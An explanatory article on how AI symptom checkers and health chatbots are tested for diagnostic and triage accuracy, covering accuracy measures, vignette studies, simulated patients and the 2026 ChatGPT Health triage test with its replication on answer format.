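# How AI symptom checkers are tested against clinicians and other diagnostic tools before release

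## What a symptom checker does and how its accuracy is measured

A symptom checker is software that turns a lay person's account of symptoms, or a photograph of their skin, into possible diagnoses, advice on how urgently to seek care, or both. Nurses have done similar work by telephone for decades, but the software lets people do it alone, often before they have spoken to a clinician. Its advice may send someone to hospital or keep them at home, so researchers test these tools and usually report an accuracy figure. Its meaning depends on which output they scored and how they decided which answers were right.

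Many people now take such questions to general-purpose chatbots. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Of these, 25% said they use AI chatbots to figure out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. In the same month KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, reported that 29% of US adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, but that includes questions about lab results and exercise routines as well as symptoms. Conversation logs give a better idea of what share of health questions concern illness. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and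 colleagues (2026) sorted over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026 and found that nearly one in five dealt with personal symptoms or conditions. One in seven of those concerned someone other than the user, such as a child or a parent.

### Three kinds of tool

The oldest kind of symptom checker is a questionnaire. Some questionnaires follow fixed rules that clinicians wrote, so anyone who doubts a piece of advice can look up the rule that produced it. Naved and Luo (2024), in *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems*, examined the products on US health systems' websites and traced some of them to the protocols of Barton Schmitt and David Thompson, which call-centre nurses have used in more than 200 million encounters. One product, Isabel's self-triage tool, asks the same seven questions whatever the complaint and computes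 one of four urgency levels. Other questionnaires use earlier answers to determine what comes next. *Performance of a new symptom checker in patient triage* describes a Canadian prototype of this kind, a decision tree with 247 questions or computing steps.

Other questionnaires start from an estimate of how likely each disease is and revise it after every answer. *A light-weight symptom checker and its methodological validation* sets out a simple version, in which experts choose the starting values and the program asks about whichever symptom currently has the highest value. A yes raises the estimate for every disease linked to that symptom, a no lowers it, and "not sure" changes nothing. The questions stop when no remaining symptom has a high enough value. Ada, a widely used checker, uses a Bayesian network, a map of diseases and symptoms that records how probable each is given the others.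 According to *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*, Ada collects age, sex, a few existing illnesses and the main complaint, asks follow-up questions, and returns one to five possible conditions with a recommended level of urgency.

Chatbots are the second kind. They run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and answer in free conversation. Users can write whatever they choose, and since July 2026 US users of ChatGPT have also been able to connect their medical records and Apple Health data. Chatbots reply in prose that may contain a ranked list of diagnoses, advice to see a doctor, both or neither, so testers often have to instruct the model to give a definite answer before they can score it.

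How much information a chatbot gets from a patient depends on who leads the conversation. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of an experimental Google chatbot. One version let the user lead. The other four drew out more information before giving their final list of diagnoses, using either standard history-taking questions or questions the model chose, and were on average about 28% more accurate. A chatbot's answers can also vary between runs of the same case. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) ran 40 written cases through two LLM triage tools 20 times each. The tool that relied on prompting alone gave a case its most common urgency level in 85% of runs on average. The other tool, which added triage rules to the prompt, gave each case the same level every time.

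Skin apps analyse a photograph, sometimes with a few facts such as age and the place on the body. A neural network trained on labelled images gives each possible condition a score. The app then lists the highest-scoring conditions, or compares one score with a cut-off and reports a risk level, for instance that a mole looks suspicious and a doctor should examine it. The network has no information about skin the user did not photograph. Many chatbots now accept photographs too, so the two categories overlap.

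### Diagnosis and triage

Testers score symptom checkers on two outputs, diagnosis and triage. The diagnosis is usually a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Triage is advice on how urgently, and where, the person should seek care. Many tools offer both. *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* covers eight checkers, of which seven gave both and one gave only diagnoses. The terms of use for all eight stated that they were "not designed to provide medical diagnosis, advice, or treatment".

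A tool can be good at triage and poor at diagnosis because urgent symptoms often call for the same action whatever their cause. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) gives the example of severe chest pain with breathlessness, which calls for emergency care even if nobody yet knows the cause. The designer of the Canadian prototype applied this principle by discarding every diagnostic question that did not change the triage recommendation.

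A symptom checker can also name the right diagnosis but misjudge its urgency, because the same condition can be mild or severe. An asthma attack may need an inhaler at home or an ambulance, so a tool that answers "asthma" still has to work out which. Treatment advice can also be wrong when the diagnosis is right. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) cites an experiment with simulated patients in which ChatGPT suggested unnecessary or harmful medicines in 23 of 27 trials, and its diagnosis was correct in 16 of those 23.

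Researchers tend to regard triage as more useful than diagnosis. Pairon, Philips and Verhoeven (2023), in *A scoping review on the use and usefulness of online symptom checkers*, argue that getting people to appropriate care does more for their health than naming the cause, and Kopka and colleagues left diagnosis out of their review. The public seems to value diagnosis more, at least from chatbots, since more Americans use them to find a cause than to decide whether to seek care. A tool that has passed only a triage test has not been tested on diagnosis, which many of its users want.

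### The measures

Suppose that 1,000 people with chest pain use a symptom checker and that 100 of them need emergency care. The counts below are invented.

| | Needs emergency care | Does not need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool advises emergency care | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Tool advises something less urgent | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the problem whom the tool does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. A user knows only the tool's answer, and the predictive values measure how often that answer is right. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who need emergency care, here 80 of 170, or 47%. It falls as the illness becomes rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged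 people who do not need emergency care, here 810 of 830, or about 98%.

Overall accuracy is 89%, since the tool was right about 890 people. A tool that never sent anyone to hospital would score 90%.

Most classifiers compute a score and flag everyone above a cut-off. If the developer lowers the cut-off, the same checker might catch 95 of the 100 emergencies but raise 270 false alarms instead of 90. To describe a tool across all possible cut-offs, researchers plot sensitivity against the share of healthy people wrongly flagged and measure the area under the curve. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. The area is a fair way to compare two algorithms, but users encounter only one cut-off, and two apps with the same area can miss very different numbers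 of emergencies.

The usual measure for lists of diagnoses is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k on the list. The result depends heavily on k. In a 2015 audit of 23 symptom checkers, which Pairon and colleagues summarise, the correct diagnosis came first in 34% of cases and was in the top 20 in 58%. Breda and colleagues report 77.7% for SymptomAI at k = 5. That is probably real progress, but the two studies used different cases, different ways of establishing the correct answer, and different values of k. Even when the correct diagnosis is in the top 5, the user may still see four wrong suggestions and have no way to tell which one is right.

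Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage means advising more. In the table, 20 people are under-triaged, which is 2% of all users or 20% of the emergencies. Studies report both kinds of figure, and the rate among the most urgent cases can be much higher than the overall rate. Heerschap and colleagues ran their two tools on 10,030 past emergency department cases, graded on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale on which level 1 is the most urgent. The better tool matched the recorded level exactly in 57.5% of cases, over-triaged 29.5% and under-triaged 13.1%, but it under-triaged 67.1% of the level 1 patients, almost always by one level. The study also reports "acceptable" accuracy, which counts advice one level too urgent as correct. The better tool scored 86.1% on that measure.

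A symptom checker's average accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Kopka and colleagues pooled studies of older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that the models were right in 94.1% of cases that needed non-urgent care from a doctor and 10.8% of those that needed only self-care. A tool that sent nearly everyone to a doctor would produce a similar pattern, and it would score very well on a test set with few self-care cases.

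### What the tool is measured against

All these calculations require a reference standard, which is the method used to decide the correct answer for each case. For a suspicious mole, it can be a biopsy. For everyday illness, it is often less reliable. Breda and colleagues, for example, relied on what participants said a clinician had told them. The correct triage level is even harder to establish, because no laboratory test shows how urgent a case was. Naved and Luo point out that clinicians triage the same patient differently, and that a record of where a patient went does not establish that it was the right place. In most of the studies that Kopka and colleagues reviewed, two or more doctors rated each case independently and then discussed their disagreements, but some studies relied on the judgment of a single triage nurse.

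The comparator is whatever the tool has to beat. It can be confused with the reference standard because doctors can serve as either. They may sit on a panel that sets the correct answers, or they may attempt the cases and be scored themselves, which makes them the comparator. Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues (2019), in *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, treated current practice, meaning assessment by telephone or face to face, as the ideal comparator. Kopka and colleagues prefer unaided lay people, reasoning that a mediocre tool may still help those who would judge worse alone but adds nothing for those who judge well. In the studies they reviewed, lay people averaged between 47.3% and 62.4% on triage, and individual LLM results ranged from 57.8% to 76.0%.

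Studies also differ in whether they use existing cases or new ones. A retrospective study, such as the one by Heerschap and colleagues, uses cases already on file. It is quick and can be very large, but the files contain only what a professional thought worth recording. A prospective study enrols patients as they arrive, before anyone knows the outcome, and can have them describe their symptoms in their own words. Some studies mix the two. In the SymptomAI study, the participants were live users, but the clinicians in the comparison worked from saved transcripts and could not ask further questions.

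### The usual order of evidence

Testing normally starts with vignettes, short written patient cases with an agreed answer, because they are cheap and every tool gets identical input. *CARE-Bench* (2026) describes triage tests in which the tool usually receives a completed case and returns one urgency category, which shows whether it can reach the right answer from a tidy description. Stored patient data, such as records or photographs, can show whether the tool also works on real cases, with their gaps, ambiguity and natural mix of conditions. Real users then operate the tool, because neither test shows whether lay people can supply the information it needs and understand its output. Supervised use with patients next tests whether the advice is safe for people who are ill at the time, with a clinician ready to correct it. A randomised controlled trial, where chance decides who gets the tool,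 is needed to establish whether patients fare better with it than without it. Because trials are limited in size and length, only monitored use after release can show whether rare harms appear and whether performance holds as the software and its users change.

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* sets two requirements for self-triage advice: it must be accurate, and it must improve users' decisions. Most research has tested accuracy, usually with fictitious vignettes, the least expensive method. Of the 14 studies of conventional symptom checkers that Kopka and colleagues found, eight used fictitious vignettes, three used real cases entered afterwards, and three had patients enter their own symptoms. None of the four LLM studies in the same review had patients enter their own symptoms.

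People are already using chatbots for health advice before this sequence of tests is complete, so some of the evidence now comes from actual use. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and had another LLM rate the safety of 15,555 health conversations. It rated roughly one in five as high-risk. When the rating model also received what the same user had disclosed in earlier conversations, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, because some advice, such as to fast, is harmless for most adults but dangerous for someone with an ulcer. The ratings came from a model and measure risk, so they don't show how many people were harmed. A vignette would be unlikely to expose this problem, since its author normally includes relevant conditions such as the ulcer.

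## Written patient cases as a test, and what they leave out

In a vignette study, a tester enters each written case into the symptom checker, and researchers compare the output with the agreed answer. Researchers also test doctors with such cases, so they can compare the two directly. They can also test a dozen apps on a heart attack case without putting anyone at risk.

### The 45 cases that later studies reused

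Much of this research goes back to one set of 45 cases, which Semigran and colleagues at Harvard Medical School took from textbooks and other medical sources for their 2015 audit of 23 symptom checkers. Fifteen of the patients needed emergency care, 15 needed a doctor but not urgently, and 15 could look after themselves. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, 2022) reports that the triage advice in that audit was appropriate in 57% of cases. Depending on the product, the correct diagnosis came first in 5% to 50% of cases.

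The Harvard group then gave the same cases to 234 doctors on an online platform. Riboli-Sasco, El-Osta and colleagues (2023) report in *Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Online Symptom Checkers* that the doctors put the correct diagnosis first in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the checkers. Hammoud (2024) notes in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers* that the checkers did better on common and mild conditions, while the doctors did better on rare and urgent ones. Mistakes on rare and urgent conditions are likely to do patients the most harm.

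In 2020 Schmieding and colleagues entered the 45 cases into 22 checkers. The median checker's triage accuracy was 55.8%, close to the 59.1% found in 2015. But checkers had become less likely to advise emergency care, even when it was needed. The median checker recognised 86% of the emergencies in 2015 and only 52% in 2020, while its specificity for emergencies rose from 82% to 93%. Part of the shift reflects turnover in the market, since only eight of the 15 checkers that gave triage advice in 2015 were still available. Five of those eight had improved.

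Diagnosis seemed to improve over the same period, with the median checker listing the correct condition first in 45.5% of cases, up from 35.5%. This did little to improve the triage advice. In both years, when a checker listed the correct condition first, it still got the urgency wrong 38% of the time.

### Four hundred cases, six checkers and three doctors

Hammoud reports a much larger test, with 400 cases, and describes each step in enough detail to show how such a study works. All the paper's authors worked for Avey, whose new symptom checker was one of the six tested, and the lead author founded the company.

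Three doctors on the company's team compiled the cases from licensing-exam material and medical textbooks. The cases covered 14 body systems, and 55.5% concerned common conditions. Each case listed the symptoms the patient had and those the patient did not have, because a checker's questions cover both. Each case ended with the main diagnosis and a ranked list of other plausible ones.

Seven outside doctors then reviewed every case independently. They could reject a case and propose changes, and a case entered the test only when at least five accepted it. Three doctors, one of whom had also been a reviewer, typed the cases into Avey, Ada, K Health, Buoy, Babylon and WebMD between November 2021 and January 2022. Each doctor took a third of the cases and ran them through all six checkers. They answered the checkers' questions from the text, and used their own judgment where the text had no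 answer.

For the comparison with clinicians, three family doctors with an average of 16.6 years' experience read the cases without the answers and wrote their own lists of diagnoses. They could not look anything up or question the patient. A diagnosis counted as correct if it was another name for the agreed condition, an umbrella term for it or a directly related disease.

The study scored the lists on seven measures. Three are top-k accuracy for k = 1, 3 and 5. The other four use the whole list:

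- Recall is the share of the agreed diagnoses that the tool listed.
- Precision is the share of the tool's list that appears among the agreed diagnoses.
- The F1 score combines recall and precision, since a tool can raise its recall simply by listing more conditions, at the cost of precision.
- Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, measures whether the tool put the conditions in the right order.

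An invented case shows how the last two work. A young woman has pain low on the right side of her abdomen, and the agreed list is appendicitis, ovarian torsion and ectopic pregnancy, in that order. A checker answers with ovarian torsion, appendicitis, gastroenteritis and kidney stone. It has found two of the three agreed diagnoses, so recall is 0.67, and two of its own four are on the agreed list, so precision is 0.50. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum:

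2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50) = 0.57

For NDCG, the three agreed diagnoses are worth 3, 2 and 1 points according to their rank. The usual formula divides each diagnosis's points by log₂(position + 1), where position is its place in the tool's list. A condition in first place keeps its full value, one in second place keeps 63% and one in third keeps 50%. The checker earns 2 for ovarian torsion and 3 × 0.63 for appendicitis, or 3.89 in all. A perfect list would earn 3 + 2 × 0.63 + 1 × 0.50, or 4.76. Dividing the first total by the second gives an NDCG of 0.82.

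The same answer scores zero on top-1 accuracy and full marks on top-3. None of the seven measures accounts for how dangerous a missed condition is. The checker missed an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill, and would have lost as many points for missing a harmless condition in third place.

Avey scored highest of the six checkers on every measure except precision, where Ada was slightly ahead. Avey listed the main diagnosis first in 67.5% of cases, compared with 54.2% for Ada, roughly a quarter each for K Health, Buoy and WebMD, and about 2% for Babylon. The table compares Avey with the three doctors.

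| Measure (%) | Avey | Doctors' average | Lowest and highest doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 67.5 | 61.2 | 49.7–72.5 |
| Top-3 accuracy | 87.3 | 72.5 | 62.0–88.2 |
| Top-5 accuracy | 90.0 | 72.9 | 62.7–88.5 |
| Recall | 72.9 | 46.6 | 41.2–57.3 |
| Precision | 43.7 | 69.5 | 58.6–78.1 |
| F1 score | 54.6 | 55.3 | 48.4–63.7 |
| NDCG | 76.6 | 61.2 | 52.2–73.5 |

The doctors' accuracy hardly rises between the top 3 and the top 5, which suggests that they seldom named more than three conditions. Avey's longer lists gave it more chances to include the right one, so its 17-point lead on top-5 accuracy is partly due to list length. Top-1 accuracy is a fairer comparison, and Avey leads by 6.3 percentage points on it (the paper reports 10.2%, which is the relative difference). The best and worst doctors were 22.8 points apart on the same measure. The study used only three doctors, all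 recruited through the authors' professional contacts, and a different three could easily have reversed the result.

### Which cases count

Babylon scored 2% largely because it produced a list of diagnoses for only 34 of the 400 cases, and Hammoud could only guess why. Its first diagnosis was right in about nine cases, which is 26% of those 34, much the same as Buoy or WebMD. Other checkers failed to give a list less often. K Health rejected 35 cases because it accepted only adults, and could not start on 18 more because its search did not recognise the main complaint.

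Cases that a symptom checker declines to assess can reasonably be excluded from its score or counted as failures. An app for adults has not misdiagnosed a child it declined to assess, but the parent still gets no diagnosis. Excluding these cases makes products harder to compare, because each may be scored on a different set. Hammoud therefore also scored five of the checkers, without Babylon, on only the cases for which all five had produced a list. Avey still scored highest, but its lead over Buoy shrank by almost half, and Buoy moved narrowly ahead of K Health.

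Schmieding and colleagues left out any case that a checker could not process. Testing 22 checkers on 45 cases should have produced 990 pieces of triage advice, but they obtained 796. The two checkers that came close to the doctors' 72% on diagnosis were both scored on only some of the cases. If the omitted cases were harder than average, those scores are too high. In their 2025 review, Kopka and colleagues mention one remedy, a "Capability Comparison Score" that accounts for the difficulty of the cases each tool could and could not handle. Only one of the 19 studies they reviewed had used it.

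### Who types the cases in

A checker's score also depends on who enters the case. *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers* (Meczner, 2024) measured this effect in an app made by Healthily, which employed most of the researchers. Lay testers, three in each round, entered 114 cases from the UK's Royal College of General Practitioners. In the first round, they chose how to word the patient's main complaint, and all three received the same top diagnosis in only 32% of cases. When the same people repeated the exercise about six months later, each got the same top diagnosis as before about half the time.

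By the final round, the testers had a prescribed main complaint for every case and strict rules for answering the app's questions. All three now agreed in 64% of cases, but the app's accuracy still varied by tester, at 43.9%, 50.9% and 57%. This 13-point spread, from one app and one set of cases, is larger than the improvement in diagnosis between 2015 and 2020 and twice Avey's lead over the doctors.

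Most of the studies in Kopka and colleagues' review used a single typist to enter the cases, and only two reported that the typists did not know the correct answers. Someone who knows that the answer is meningitis may unintentionally say yes when the app asks about a stiff neck. Researchers also disagree about who the typist should be. Hammoud argues for doctors, because checkers ask questions that the vignette does not answer and a doctor can supply sensible answers. Schmieding and colleagues used one research assistant, who had no clinical training and was not a native English speaker, and considered this their study's greatest limitation. A doctor's input probably gives a better estimate of what the algorithm can do, but it is a poor guide to how well the app will work for a worried parent.

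Meczner proposes reporting the algorithm's performance separately from testers' errors. Two researchers compared every session with the original case, discarded those in which the tester had added, missed or misread something, and repeated the test for any case left without a faithful session. Accuracy in the faithful sessions was 56.1%. Even under the strictest instructions, all three testers had entered the details faithfully in only 31% of cases.

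### Who wrote the cases, and who has seen them

A company that writes the cases for a test of its own product can gain an advantage without cheating. Its doctors know which conditions the product covers and which questions it asks, and they may well describe patients in the terms it handles best. In the Avey study, the company's team added details that it expected the checkers to ask about. The seven outside reviewers could judge whether each case was medically sound, but a set of sound cases could still favor Avey. To its credit, the company published all 400 cases and screenshots of every checker's output, so rivals can repeat the test.

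Schmieding and colleagues warn that developers may have trained their apps on the Harvard cases, which had been public for five years when the team reused them. If so, the apparent gain in diagnosis might not extend to new patients. This is harder to rule out with LLMs, because a model may have been trained on a published case and its answer from the web without anyone intending it.

With so many sources of variation, the same product can score well in one study and poorly in another. In *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*, Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2022) reviewed ten studies, eight of which included WebMD. WebMD put the correct diagnosis first in 3% of cases in a study of emergency patients with hepatitis C, its lowest result, and in 53% in a study of general cases adapted for Australia, its highest. In Kopka and colleagues' review, the triage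 accuracy of another checker, Symptomate, ranged from 11.5% to 77.8%. Riboli-Sasco and colleagues found the 14 studies they reviewed too different to combine into a single estimate. The reviews agree that these older checkers were mostly mediocre and varied widely, but they can't be used to rank one product above another unless both were given the same test.

### Simulated patients

Chatbots hold a conversation, so testers can no longer just tick boxes, and some developers have used a second LLM to play the patient. Bhatt, Ayyagari and Mishra (2024), in *A Scalable Approach to Benchmarking the In-Conversation Differential Diagnostic Accuracy*, did this with Avey's 400 cases to test August, their own company's chatbot. The simulated patient was told to use simple language, start with the most distressing symptom, answer only what the chatbot asked and never go beyond the case. Doctors read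 the conversations and decided whether August had reached the agreed diagnosis. Its first suggestion was correct in 81.8% of cases, after an average of 16 questions.

The simulated patient follows the same instructions every time, which removes much of the variation between human typists. A company can rerun hundreds of conversations after every update. The method also tests whether the chatbot asks the right questions.

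Bhatt and colleagues compared August's 81.8% with older figures of 67.5% for Avey, 54.2% for Ada and 49.7% to 72.5% for the three doctors, and concluded that August had outperformed them all. But the doctors had read a written case and could not ask questions, and human typists had operated Avey and Ada nearly three years earlier. The rules for a match had also changed, and August's were stricter in that they did not accept umbrella terms. The cases had been available online, and the paper itself names exposure in training data as a weakness of conventional vignette tests. Having a simulated patient reword the case does not solve this, because the telling combination of symptoms stays the same. August may well be better than Avey was in 2021, but the difference in scores is a poor measure of how much better.

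Simulated patients are also unusually cooperative. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that theirs wrote grammatical English and answered the chatbot's questions accurately, while real patients forget things, leave them out or dwell on the wrong symptom. In their triage study, Heerschap and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to run a triage tool, the simulated patient and an automated judge of the results. A tool and a simulated patient that run on the same model may interpret each other's messages more accurately than a person or another model would, and the judge may miss the tool's errors because it is prone to the same ones. Good results from tests without real users can also mislead. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found that models with strong benchmark scores gave inaccurate and inconsistent answers when 1,298 people in the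 UK used them.

### Cases in patients' own words

Textbook cases are tidy because their writers start from a diagnosis and write down what points to it. Some include information that nobody has at home. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* has two versions of each of its 30 scenarios, one with added laboratory values, vital signs and examination findings. Real accounts are messier, and checkers seem to do worse on them. According to Riboli-Sasco and colleagues, eight checkers in a 2020 study were less accurate on cases from transcripts of calls to a British health helpline than on the other cases.

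Cases can instead come from people who were actually deciding what to do. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) used 45 descriptions that people had posted in an online community when asking whether they needed care. Two doctors agreed on the urgency of each case. There were two emergencies, 30 cases for a doctor and 13 for self-care, which matched the mix of problems that people bring to the internet. *CARE-Bench* cites another 2026 study in which a model had to sort patients' messages to an online care service into four levels of urgency.

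Kopka, He and Feufel gave each case ten times to each of 22 ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, which they tested in January 2026. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and the worst 44%. Newer models were no better overall. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made 217 errors in 450 answers, and 216 of those errors advised more urgent care than the patient needed. Nine of the 22 models never recommended self-care when it was enough. The best model on those cases, o4-mini-high, got 48% of them right.

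The 74% is seven points higher than the 67% that sending everyone to a doctor within the week would score on these cases. The same advice would score 33% on the Harvard set, which is split equally among three levels of urgency. A realistic mix of cases gives a better idea of how often users would get the right advice, but this one included only two emergencies, too few to establish whether a model is safe. The low scores on self-care are better supported, although they are based on posts from just 13 people.

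### Why near-perfect scores do not separate systems

LLMs do far better on some other written tests. In HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, Kopka refers to repeated reports of near-perfect results in medical licensing exams and warns that people wrongly take them as a sign that the models give patients reliable advice. Exam questions supply the relevant facts and have answers that their writers consider settled, unlike a person's question about whether to stay at home.

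High scores also make systems hard to compare. On a set of 45 cases, each case is worth 2.2 percentage points, so a system that gets 43 right scores 96% and one that gets all 45 right scores 100%. That two-case difference could easily be due to chance. Even with 400 cases, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about two points either way. The agreed answers may also be open to dispute. Schmieding and colleagues point out that more than one diagnosis or level of urgency may be reasonable when a patient first describes a new complaint, before any tests. If doctors would dispute the agreed answer in 3% of cases, a score of 99% does not show better medical judgment than a score of 97%, because the higher-scoring system may only have matched the panel's preferences more closely.

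A case distinguishes between systems only if some get it right and others get it wrong. In the ChatGPT test by Kopka and colleagues, every model solved three of the 45 cases every time, and no model ever solved three others, all of which were self-care cases. Only the remaining 39 cases could therefore show differences between the models.

Differences between systems can reappear when the questions are harder. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* describes a test with 150 written questions about breathing and lung problems, ranging from general education to emergencies. ChatGPT-5.5 met doctors' standards for an acceptable answer in 88.0% of its replies, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 81.3% and Grok 4.1 in 74.0%. All three did well on the low-risk questions and worse as the risk rose, with Grok 4.1 declining the most. A test with only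 the low-risk questions would have shown little difference between them.

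## How answer format and scoring change a triage result

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published the first independent test of ChatGPT Health, the health section of OpenAI's chatbot. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. A team at Macquarie University in Sydney then ran the same emergency cases through six other models and got under-triage rates from 17% to 50%, depending on the wording of the question and the answer format they requested.

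### The test of ChatGPT Health

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, ran the test within days of the product's launch on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* covers 30 scenarios, with and without test results, or 60 vignettes in all. Three doctors, all authors of the study, rated each vignette on a four-level scale:

- A: stay at home and keep an eye on the symptoms
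- B: a doctor's appointment some time in the coming weeks
- C: medical attention within 24 to 48 hours
- D: the emergency room, immediately

Three raters settled on a single triage level for half the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other half, which were borderline cases. Their separate ratings agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), though all three worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled.

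Each of the 60 vignettes then ran in 16 variants. The variants changed the patient's race (Black or white) and gender (man or woman), whether the message mentioned friends or relatives playing down the symptoms, and whether it mentioned an obstacle to care, such as having no insurance. This produced 960 responses, each from a new conversation.

When only one triage level was correct, ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale. It was right in 93.0% of responses at level B and 76.9% at level C, but only 35.2% at level A and 48.4% at level D. In 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies, it under-triaged by choosing level C.

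A reassuring remark from a relative had a statistically significant effect only in the borderline cases. There, the advice differed from the baseline answer in 32 of 240 responses with the remark and 8 of 240 without it. Of those 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more, so the remark made the advice less stable without pushing it strongly in one direction. Only 3 of the 480 borderline responses recommended less urgent care than the lower accepted level. In the clear urgent cases, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

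### Sixty-four answers to four cases

The 64 emergency responses came from four vignettes, two about an asthma attack and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 13 of 16 variants with test results and 15 of 16 without. It under-triaged ketoacidosis in 5 of 16 variants with test results and 0 of 16 without.

If the 64 responses were independent, the standard error of the 51.6% rate would be

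√(0.516 × 0.484 / 64) = 0.062

and the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, would run from 39% to 64%. But they are not independent. Changing the patient's race or gender leaves the symptoms as they were, so answers to the same case tend to be right or wrong together. A fairer calculation treats each vignette as one observation. The four rates are 81%, 94%, 31% and 0%. Their mean is still 51.6%, but their standard deviation is 43.7 percentage points, so the standard error is

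43.7 / √4 = 21.9 points

With only four observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 3.18, so the interval is 51.6% plus or minus 70 points, which covers every possible rate. The 64 responses provide about as much information on emergencies in general as five independent responses would, and even that is an overestimate because the four vignettes describe only two patients. The 16 variants do give a good estimate of how often ChatGPT Health got these particular cases wrong.

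According to the review file for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a peer reviewer objected before publication that variants which barely affect the output do not amount to 960 separate tests. The researchers accepted that the emergency sample was small but replied that the failures were unambiguous. They also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection), and ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency room in all 128 responses. Including these responses would lower the under-triage rate from 52% (33 of 64) to 17% (33 of 192). Neither figure estimates the rate for emergencies in general, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose to write.

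Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, the same 960 prompts. The tool under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies. They resampled clusters of related responses to account for the repeated variants, but the comparison with ChatGPT Health is still based on the same two patients.

### The objection to the forced letter

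The Mount Sinai prompt required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, give an explanation of up to 150 words, choose one letter, and state its confidence as a percentage. It had to choose even if it would normally ask clarifying questions.

A reviewer suggested letting the model answer freely and mapping its replies to the scale afterwards. The researchers kept the forced choice of a letter because it made scoring reproducible and left less room for interpretation. They had not tried other wordings, and they added to the paper that a forced choice may hide the hedged advice the model would give in an open conversation. They also argued that the model was unlikely to do better with real users than with the vignettes, which were organised and complete.

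An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". In a statement to Medical Economics, the company said that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it so far. The test did not allow follow-up questions, but OpenAI gave no evidence in either statement that the product does better when it can ask them.

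### The Macquarie replication

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the evaluation format affects triage results. They used general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia.

Their first study used 17 new scenarios, which LLMs had written under a doctor's direction. Five models answered them under exam-style rules like Mount Sinai's, and then as patient-style messages without rules. Accuracy was 63.6% with the rules and 70.1% without them. The effect was much larger in the asthma case, which the team ran 25 times in each format with the same content. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it every time in free text,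 and two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

This result supported OpenAI's objection less strongly than it first seemed to. The team used its own scenarios, and its ketoacidosis patient was much more obviously ill than Mount Sinai's. The comparison also changed the background instructions along with the answer format. An early version of the paper, which contained only this study, was titled *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*.

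The second study used the baseline variant of Mount Sinai's 60 vignettes. An LLM rewrote each as a patient's message without adding or removing facts, and a doctor on the team checked the rewrites and had eight replaced. Six models then answered in four formats.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Within the accepted range, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, 4 emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
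| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's message | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

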